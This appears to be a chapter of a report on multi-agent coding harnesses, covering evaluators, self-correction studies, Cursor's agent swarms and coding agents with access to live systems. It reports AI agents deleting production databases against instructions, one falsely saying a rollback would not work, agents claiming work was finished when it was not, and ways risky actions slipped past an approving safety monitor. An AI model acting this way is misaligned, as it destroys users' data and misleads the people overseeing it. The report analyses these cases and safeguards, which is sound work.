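Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. With Opus 4.5, the applications were close to that limit, and the evaluator found significant faults throughout. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary for much of the work but still useful for the hardest parts. This conclusion agrees with the break-even condition for checks and resembles the uncertain 45% threshold for teams, but Rajasekaran gives no number for the limit. It is based on experience with a few applications, not on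 repeated runs of the same task with and without the evaluator.

### Evaluators for newer Claude models

Anthropic has since released several stronger models, and has removed other parts but kept separate evaluators. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes how Anthropic deleted over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Claude Code now loads instructions for verification and code review only when it needs them. Anthropic still suggests using separate agents to check work against a rubric, a written list of grading criteria.

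Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, recommends regular checks during long tasks, with separate agents comparing the work with its specification. It states that verifiers with a fresh context "tend to outperform self-critique", but gives no figures. Opus 4.6 could do without checks along the way in a two-hour build, but Fable 5 can work for days, so a task may again be long enough to need them.

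Anthropic has also turned the evaluator into a product feature called "outcomes". The user writes a rubric, and a grader that can't see the working agent's reasoning sends the work back until it meets the rubric. Anthropic's *Outcomes* gives the example of a research brief with citations, which might have thin coverage or a quotation that no longer matches its source. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the feature raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. That fits Rajasekaran's conclusion, but the figure is the best result from the vendor's own tests, and the rubric may account for some of the gain.

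Prabaker and Wilson thought the complete harness suited mainly new projects, unless a team tested and adapted it extensively. They named no internal production tool that the harness had built from start to finish.

If better models are expensive, they may also make harness design more worthwhile. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who argues that improving a harness used to seem pointless because the next model would solve most of the harness's problems at the same price or less. Fable's high price made developers think about which model to give each task. A team might therefore keep separate roles to save money, even if its strongest model could do the whole task alone.

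### Can a model correct its own work?

Controlled experiments support the idea that a separate judge is better than self-criticism, though the older ones used much weaker models. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again, without outside information. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. It rose, to 97.5%, only when the researchers used the correct answers to stop the model from changing answers that were already right.

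They also found that some earlier gains from self-correction came from poor initial prompts. On one writing task, the review prompt contained requirements that the first prompt had not stated clearly. When the first prompt included them, the score was 81.8%, and a review then lowered it to 75.1%. Rajasekaran's web pages similarly improved before any feedback, because the generator already had the criteria. But Rajasekaran's evaluator had the outside information that these models lacked, because it could press a button and check the result.

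A model that leaves an error in place may not know better, or it may fail to use what it knows. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and let the model continue. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

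A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 40% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 50%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' average by 89.3%, so they often had the knowledge to correct their errors.

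Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show a writer correcting a mistake. Training data for reasoning models contain many such corrections, so the problem is probably smaller in current agents. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. This share is not comparable with the blind spot, because the models may not have known enough to correct the rest. Presenting a model's work as somebody else's may therefore help with only a small share of its real mistakes.

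Judges may also prefer their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 preferred its own text in 59% of comparisons and the alternative in 18%, with no clear preference in the rest. When they trained GPT-3.5 to recognise its own text, its recognition rate rose from 27% to 85% and its preference for that text rose from 30% to 85%. But training it on text length raised its preference to 49% without improving recognition, so recognition can't be the only cause.

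A model may also prefer its own text because it is better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten recent models gave to their own and other models' work. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 scored their own work significantly higher, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored theirs significantly lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. Self-preference is therefore a weaker reason to use a separate judge than it seemed in 2024.

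### What a fresh reviewer gains and loses

A model can review its own work in a new session, without the conversation that produced the work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of work with 150 planted errors. The material was of the same kind as in Song's test of a second model. The F1 score in the table combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct.

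| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| In the session that produced the work | 27.1% |
| A second review in that session | 21.7% |
| New session, with the original instructions | 23.8% |
| New session, with only the finished work | 28.6% |

The fresh review clearly beat a second review in the old session, but its lead over a single review in that session was not statistically significant. The first version of Song's paper reported a significant lead. Song later excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they might not have been the model's own output. Adding more fresh reviews may not help either, since *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) found no benefit from going beyond one round.

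A model judging its own work can also be too strict. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and then had different models review the same solutions. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini could revise it once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Repaired | Spoiled | Correct at the end |
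|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Same model | 85% | 35% | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The same-model reviewer caught the most errors but also rejected 18 correct answers. This did little damage only because Gemini kept its original answer in 15 of those cases. In the other three, Gemini changed a right answer to a wrong one. An evaluator's false alarms can therefore do more harm if the generator starts to follow the evaluator's advice more closely. The test was small, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the same-model reviewer and gpt-oss-20b. The reviewers also differed in both ability and origin, which was a problem in Song's test of a second model too.

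A fresh reviewer may also lack information it needs. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted faults in 47 software design documents and scripted a conversation for each, in which a developer and an agent agreed on the design. In one example, the developer wanted chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document specified five minutes. A reviewer who reads only the document can understand it perfectly and still miss this fault.

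Farrag gave the documents to a Claude Opus model in a new session, either alone or with the conversation:

| Planted fault | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| The document leaves out an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts an agreement found only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The fault is visible in the document itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

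The 0.2% is low by design, because Farrag chose faults that were not visible in the document alone. The more useful result is that reading the conversation hardly affected the detection of visible faults, even though the prompt presented it as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. This is consistent with Prabaker and Wilson's advice to keep the generator's record from the evaluator, because Farrag's scripted conversations recorded what the developer wanted, whereas a generator's record also contains arguments that the work is finished.

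Farrag also tested a Google plugin that divides the review into five stages with separate agents. Working from the document alone, the plugin found 44.9% of the faults in 9 minutes, while a single reviewer found 50.4% in 1.8 minutes. Giving the reviewer the agreed requirements helped far more than adding review stages. A sprint contract could supply those requirements without the rest of the conversation, although Farrag did not test one.

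## Cursor's coding swarms, from shared locks to planners and workers

Anthropic's harness used three agents to build one application. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, wanted to know whether hundreds of agents could work on one program at once. Its engineer Wilson Lin began in November 2025 with a web browser, an enormous task but one with detailed public standards to follow. Lin tried several ways of dividing the work before one ran for a week without help.

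### Equal agents and a shared file

In *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026), Lin reports that a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote good code in small pieces, but lost track of the project and often stopped and claimed success far too early. Lin then tried a group of agents with equal roles. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To keep two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it, and the others had to wait.

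The agents held locks for too long, failed to release them, or changed the file without holding one. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three, according to Lin's earlier account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Lin replaced the locks with a simpler rule, under which an agent's update failed only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but no agent was responsible for the difficult parts of the browser. The agents made small, safe changes, and the project hardly advanced.

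### Planner, executor, workers and judge

The next design had four roles. A planner wrote out the approach and the expected results. An executor was responsible for completing the plan and gave tasks to workers. When the executor finished, an independent judge decided whether the job was done or needed another round.

This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. The planner also made the whole plan in advance. An agent that went in the wrong direction could continue that way until the next round.

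Lin therefore merged the planner and the executor into one agent that could change its plan at any time and did not have to wait for every worker. He also removed the judge, because the agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to the end. The executor now had to plan, do research, assign tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge changes and decide when the work was finished. It started to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself, assign only a few narrow tasks, and report that the project was complete when it wasn't.

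Lin blames the number of duties, which is plausible, but the premature reports of completion may also have had a simpler cause: no independent judge was left to contradict them.

### Recursive planners and isolated workers

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. When it can split off a part, it creates a subplanner for that part, and subplanners can do the same. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers. It then sends the planner that requested the task a handoff describing its work, concerns, findings and departures from the instructions, so the planner can change its plan.

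Isolation keeps a worker's context small, but the worker also knows little about the rest of the system. It depends on the planner to describe the task correctly.

Lin told the developer Simon Willison in an interview that the swarm had about 2,000 agents at its peak, with roughly 300 on each machine (Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). It made about 1,000 commits (saved code changes) per hour. Most commits did not conflict with other changes, because the planners had kept the tasks from overlapping. In a week, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code.

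Lin's accounts differ on whether this swarm had a judge. The earlier one describes a judge at the end of each cycle, but in the later one, the judge was removed before the final design.

### Two checks that Cursor removed

An early version of the swarm had an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts before any work was merged into the shared code. Work piled up because hundreds of workers depended on one integrator. At 1,000 commits an hour, a single agent would have 3.6 seconds to handle each one. Changing the prompts did not help, so Cursor removed the integrator and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves.

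The break-even condition for checks leaves out this kind of delay, because it counts only repaired and spoiled work. Lin published no figures on the errors the integrator caught, so it is unclear how much quality Cursor gave up for the extra speed.

Cursor also dropped a rule that every commit had to be completely correct. Under this rule, a single typo or changed interface could halt the whole swarm. Workers left their own tasks to fix the same error, and many got in one another's way. Without the rule, a worker could ignore a small error elsewhere and trust another agent to fix it soon.

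### A steady number of errors

Lin reports that after this change, errors did not build up and their rate stayed small and constant. This can happen when errors are repaired quickly, because the average number of unrepaired errors equals the number of new errors per hour times the average hours each one lasts. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 hourly commits break something, and that each error lasts six minutes before it is repaired. The average number of unrepaired errors is then 10 × 0.1 = 1, however long the swarm runs. If each error lasts a day, the average is 240. Errors that no agent notices are never repaired, so their number keeps growing.

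A steady error rate is therefore good evidence only about errors that agents can detect. Lin's examples are syntax errors and changed interfaces, which the compiler for the Rust programming language reports as soon as an agent tries to build the program. The compiler does not report layout errors, such as a browser putting a button in the wrong place.

Lin proposes a final check and clean-up before release. An agent would regularly take a snapshot of the code, fix the errors it finds, and put the repaired version on a separate "green" branch, while the other agents continue to work on the imperfect version.

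Such a delay is unsafe if anything acts on the code before the clean-up. Repairing a faulty payment program or deletion script does not return the money it has already sent or restore the data it has deleted. Delay is also unsafe for errors that other agents build on. In the heat pump workflow, a spelling mistake in the draft can wait until the end, but the forecast copied as a measured figure needs to be corrected before other agents use it.

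The browser was research software that nobody depended on. Cursor was more careful with its own editor, where a long agent run replaced one user interface framework with another. The change added about 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. It passed the automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. Postponing checks can leave a human reviewer with a very large change to read.

### What outsiders found in the browser

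The browser code Cursor first published had not been cleaned up effectively. A critic tried to build it two days after the announcement and got 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, and recent changes had been merged into the shared code despite failing automatic checks, as embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*.

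Willison disagreed in a Hacker News discussion that lumpa started. He wrote that the project could be built the whole time and that people had misread the failed checks. But Lin, writing on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, conceded that the harness "can occasionally leave the repo in an incomplete state" before it recovers. He also acknowledged build errors and merged a newer version to fix them. Willison's statement therefore seems too strong, at least for the public code. It is unclear how much of the repair the agents did without help.

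With the newer version, Willison could build the browser and open web pages (Willison (2026), *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). The pages were legible and looked mostly correct, although Google's search button had a huge plus sign near it. JavaScript, which many websites need, did not work yet, and an agent had switched it off. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, said he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (Goldman (2026), *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

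The most serious criticism came from Gregory Terzian, who wrote the *Servo and SpiderMonkey Report* (2024) about the browser engine Servo. In a reply to wilsonzlin, he called the browser "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real web engine. His main example was the loop that decides when to draw the page. The agents' design document placed drawing after a task and its follow-up jobs. In the HTML standard, drawing is itself a task, and the browser has to run follow-up jobs after it as well.

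A compiler can't find this kind of error, and code that follows the document will repeat it. Terzian, who posts as polyglotfacto, argued that human experts should set the architecture and review the agents' work at intervals, and that a judge agent is no substitute for a human who is responsible for the code. This is one expert's opinion, but Lin also concluded that the architecture of the first simple version of the browser could not support a complete one, and he blamed the instructions for this.

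Unclear instructions caused other problems. Lin wanted a browser written from scratch but had not listed which existing libraries the agents could use. One agent added a ready-made JavaScript engine instead of waiting for the agents that were writing one. A reviewer with the same instructions would have had no clear reason to object. Explicit rules about libraries corrected the problem in a later run.

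The amount of code is a poor measure of what the swarm achieved. Willison (2026) later described a basic but solid page renderer that one engineer and one agent built in three days with 20,000 lines of Rust. The two projects differed in scope, and a skilled person guided the smaller one, but the comparison suggests that much of the swarm's million lines may have been unnecessary.

### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

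In July 2026, Cursor tested a redesigned swarm against the old one, as Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. The agents had to write their own version of SQLite, a widely used database engine, in Rust. They had SQLite's 835-page manual but no access to the source code, the tests, the finished program or the internet.

Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, a collection of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents did not know about this test, so they could not tailor their code to it. People also read the code after each run to check for shortcuts. The models may still have seen SQLite's public source code in training, but that would have helped both swarms.

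Cursor ran both swarms with the same four combinations of models. The costs in the table come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* (2026).

| Planners | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |

The new swarm did better with every combination. After four hours, its programs answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, compared with 11% to 77% for the old swarm. All four new runs later reached 100%.

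The old swarm also scored well when given enough time. With Fable 5 as planner it eventually passed the whole suite, and with Opus 4.8 it reached 97%. But its programs were much longer. The Fable version had 64,305 lines of engine code, compared with 9,908 from the new swarm, and the Opus version had 19,013, compared with 4,645.

The two swarms differed most with Grok 4.5, where Cursor paused the old run before the end of its second hour.

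| Grok 4.5 runs | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 in under two hours | fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same part of a file and the software can't combine their changes. Much of the drop in conflicts came from the lower number of commits. The old swarm had about one conflict per commit. If the new swarm kept up its pace for four hours, it made about 2,000 commits and had at most one conflict for every two commits. Conflicts per commit therefore fell by at least half, a real improvement but a much smaller one than the totals suggest. The old swarm may have made so many commits partly because its agents kept redoing one another's work.

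### How the new swarm prevents and settles conflicts

In the old Grok run, planners that had no information about each other duplicated work, and the program ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. Cursor now instructs planners to make design decisions themselves and to divide the work so that no two branches decide the same question. Giving each decision one owner is similar to Parnas's approach, in which each module hides one decision from the others.

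Planners can still disagree, so the agents record decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision links to the relevant document. If two planners unknowingly make contradictory decisions, another agent merges their documents, and the links show which code has to change. The compiler checks that the links are valid, but it can't check that the code does what the document requires or that the decision was right, so such a link would not have exposed the browser's mistake about the HTML standard.

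When two workers changed the same lines, each used to overwrite the other's change or give up its own. A neutral agent now settles the conflict. It does part of the old integrator's job, but it handles only conflicting changes, so other changes do not have to wait for it.

Cursor also lets workers flag files that have grown too large, because many agents need to edit them at once. The system then blocks new commits to a flagged file until another agent has split it into smaller modules.

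Cursor now lets agents cause some compile errors deliberately. Agents tended to leave central code alone even when it needed to change, so they can make a focused change outside their own task and explain it in a comment. Everything that relied on the old code then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for those parts read the comment and adapt their work. This again depends on the compiler detecting the difference.

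All agents also start with a Field Guide, a folder of notes that the agents write and edit. The notes can save later agents from rediscovering the same problem, but a false note would reach every new agent. Yu and colleagues found that errors in shared input did far more damage than errors that reached only one agent. Lin calls the Field Guide's early results promising but gives no separate measurements for it.

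### Reviewers who see different things

Cursor tried giving reviewers different information, which Lin calls "review lenses". Some reviewers saw the worker's complete record, some only its output, and others only the codebase. Cursor also varied the reviewers' models and personalities.

Each view can reveal different errors. A reviewer who sees the worker's record might notice that it skipped a test, while one who sees only the code can't be persuaded by the worker's reason for skipping it. Lin found that no single type of reviewer caught everything, but reviewers caught more together when their errors were less correlated. The identical gates in the financial pipeline lacked this advantage.

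Lin suspects that these reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the runs, and notes that reviewing costs much less than the work itself. He does not report how many errors each type of reviewer found or how many false alarms it raised. As in Anthropic's music program, the cost of a review also does not include the cost of the repairs that follow.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from review. Cursor changed the planners' instructions, the design documents, the handling of conflicts, the reviews and the version control system, and compared the old swarm with the new one. To measure the effect of review, Cursor would have to run the new swarm without the reviewers. The large drop in conflicts and duplicate packages suggests, though only indirectly, that the better division of work mattered a good deal.

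Cursor also tested its own product, on a task it chose because the old swarm had struggled with it. In September 2026 it launched a feature that lets one coordinator direct thousands of agents (Lindh, *Introducing Projects*). The company had an interest in the choice of models too, since Composer is its own model and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model.

### Strong planners and cheap workers

In the cheapest run, Opus 4.8 did the planning and accounted for about two thirds of the bill, although it used a small fraction of the tokens. The Composer workers cost $411 in total, compared with $9,373 for the workers in the GPT-5.5 run.

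The Decoder attributes this difference almost entirely to the price of the models. But it also reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the cheapest run only 2.6 billion, so lower token use must explain a large part of the saving. A stronger planner did not always reduce the workers' token use, since the Composer workers used several times as many tokens with Fable 5 as planner as with Opus.

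Lin concludes that only a few decisions in a large project need the strongest models. Cursor did not try the opposite arrangement, with cheap planners and strong workers, which did slightly better in Kim and colleagues' much smaller teams.

### How complete is the database?

A score of 100% on sqllogictest shows that the program answers the test queries correctly. According to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), an outside analysis, the suite does not cover crash recovery, complex simultaneous use or the file locks that keep programs from interfering with one another. A database could therefore score 100% and still lose its data in a power cut.

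The code that Cursor published comes from an additional run with Opus 4.8 alone, which Cursor graded only informally, so readers can't use it to confirm the results of the four runs in the comparison. The outside analysis counted about 200,000 lines of Rust and 5,650 tests, but found no command-line tool and no C interface, which much existing software uses to work with SQLite. The published version also has no locks between separate programs, so two could change the same database file at once.

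The analysis also argues that SQLite was unusually well suited to a swarm. Its manual describes the intended behaviour in detail, and a program can check the answers. In most product development, people are still deciding what to build, and a fast swarm can turn a mistaken requirement into a lot of code before anyone notices.

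## Agents with access to live systems and the approval step

Cursor's swarm could leave errors to fix later because nobody depended on the browser it was building. An agent working on a live (production) system can delete customers' data or shut down a service before anyone reviews its work.

### A code freeze that existed only in the prompt

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the business software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with the coding agent of Replit, which also hosts its users' finished apps. Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent ran database queries that returned nothing, then ran commands that deleted the live data. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

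The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have lacked the information. The agent's explanation that it had panicked is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible reason for an action without any record of the real one.

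The agent could delete live data because the app used one database for both testing and real use, which SaaStr had not realised. The freeze was only a request in the prompt, with no program to enforce it. This is the weakest of the three kinds of rule that Weng and colleagues distinguish.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that they would enforce a freeze.

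According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data from a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted table, still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy of the live database with the changes applied, and waits for approval. This gives the user a chance to catch the agent's mistakes, but a careless approval can still lose data. For example, if the user renames a column and does not confirm the rename when asked, the column's data is lost. An app can also use a database from another provider, which Replit's separation of development and production presumably doesn't protect.

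### Two accounts of a disruption at AWS

The Financial Times reported that part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stopped working in December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon published a rebuttal, and GeekWire compared the two accounts.

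| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without human intervention | User error: a role with misconfigured access |
| Damage | A 13-hour interruption | One cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Second incident | AI tools were involved in another disruption | It happened elsewhere in Amazon, not at AWS |

The accounts of the cause are more compatible than they look. In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The misconfigured role explains why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. A person with the same permissions might have tried a smaller repair first.

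The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and could make changes without a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A narrower role or a second approver could have prevented the deletion, whether the engineer or the agent was at fault.

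A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site and app. Nolan reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (2026) that internal documents first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was removed before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

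### Why an irreversible action needs its check first

In Nolan's main case, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not correctly distinguish real systems from those that were safe to delete. A clean-up meant to remove duplicates then destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. AWS support helped Grigorev recover the data. He later admitted that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", and that by letting it both prepare and carry out the changes, he had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

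According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking a production environment for a test environment, and backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with production server access that wiped a finished season, so the show could not air.

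A check that runs after an agent deletes data can only report the deletion. Watching the agent and interrupting it doesn't help much either, because the damage can happen too fast. Mallett reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) that an agent in Cursor's editor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

Several protections together reduce the risk more than any one alone. Let q be the share of an agent's actions that would do serious damage, d the share of those that a review stops, and r the share of the remaining cases in which a rollback undoes the damage. The share of actions that cause permanent loss is then

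q(1 − d)(1 − r).

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the review stops 80% of these, and rollback works 90% of the time. Then two actions in a million cause permanent loss. Without the review, it would be 10 in a million, and without rollback, 20. Separate environments and narrow permissions reduce the share of actions that are dangerous, because an agent that can't write to the live database can't delete it, even by mistake.

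The calculation is valid only if the review and the rollback fail independently. They don't if the agent's permissions also let it delete the backups, so the backups need to be stored where the agent can't delete them. Rollback also can't unsend an email, and it may lose whatever customers entered after the last backup.

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes a design that combines these protections with separate roles. An analyst agent investigates a problem, drafts a change and rehearses it on a copy of the database. An auditor agent reads the request and the measurements from the copy, then approves the change, rejects it or sends it back. Only an ordinary program, the "actor", can write to a database, and it carries out only approved changes.

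In the company's own benchmark, models acting alone broke live databases 13 times. The design blocked 12 of these changes and approved 99.7% of the safe ones. With 13 cases, the true share blocked could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. These totals also don't separate the auditor's contribution from the rehearsal's, which can reveal a fault that no one would notice by reading alone.

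### How closely people read approval requests

Many agents ask a person for approval before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of such requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they read plans more closely, although people may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

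An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of an approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals give the following breakdown:

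| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers and the model tended to miss the same commands. The testers blocked 13.6% of all the commands but only about 5% of the 116 that the model let through. Having these testers review those 116 would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Repetition therefore seems to make people less attentive, much as the overloaded code reviewers in He and colleagues' study approved more changes without comment. But repetition explains only part of the problem, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. People may be more careful with their own systems than these testers were in a test environment. Anthropic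 ran the study to support making auto mode the default, and doesn't report auto mode's false alarm rates.

Many users switch the approval step off. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That works for mistakes that can be undone, but a deletion that takes nine seconds leaves the user too little time to step in.

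The same study covered about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. A harness that could reliably recognise irreversible actions and asked for approval only before those would interrupt the user about once in 125 actions. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Claude made all these classifications, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't check the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules.

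### A second model as the approver

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside its project without a review, because version control can undo the edits. The second model reviews most other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and tasks for other agents. It first runs a fast filter that gives only a yes-or-no answer and blocks uncertain actions. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it before deciding.

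Anthropic measured both kinds of error on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and invented attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Missed (52 real cases) | Missed (1,000 invented leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

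The earlier break-even condition gives a spoiled step and a repaired one the same weight, but here missing a dangerous action does far more harm than raising a false alarm. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the harness returns the refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer way. The harness stops the agent and asks the user only after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the two stages together raise about 48 false alarms for each dangerous action they stop, which is a minor inconvenience compared with losing a database. The fast filter alone would raise about 910 and block roughly one ordinary action in 12.

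In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Rajasekaran's first evaluator failed similarly, finding real faults and then approving the work.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations because they might include arguments that an action was safe or that the user had already approved it. Including the explanations and results made the model miss more unauthorised actions. Removing the user's messages as well reduced the misses further, but the model then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

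Handoffs between agents need their own check. When an orchestrator gives a task to another agent, its instruction replaces the user's message, so everything in the task appears to have the user's permission. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the handoff, while the user's original request is still visible. It reviews the second agent's actions again when the results come back, but can then only attach a warning.

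Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an outside test found a much higher miss rate of 81% on 128 ambiguous requests, partly because risky changes passed as ordinary file edits. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its own experiment suggests that this will help only if users read much more carefully than the testers did.

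### Short runs and restricted access

Companies that have deployed agents have mostly limited how long they run without human intervention. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems for which respondents reported the number of steps, 68% ran for at most ten before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five.

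Short runs leave less time for an error to spread. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a five-step run finishes without an error 77% of the time, compared with 60% for a ten-step run. But the person who steps in still has to notice the error in the remaining runs, and frequent approval requests seemed to make the testers less attentive.

The survey recruited respondents mainly through the researchers' professional networks and events, and agents can now work for much longer than they could at the time. Research prototypes in the survey ran for considerably more steps than the 86 systems in production or pilot use, but this difference can't show whether those systems reached users because their runs were short.

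Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Several limited what a mistake could do:

- One team's agents investigate faults in live systems and write reports for engineers, but cannot change anything themselves.
- Three teams let agents make changes in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, where fixed rules check the changes before they reach production.
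- One team gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it.

The last arrangement keeps the agent from doing anything its user could not do. It offers little protection when the user's own role is too broad, as it was at AWS.

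## Cheating that spreads through a group of agents

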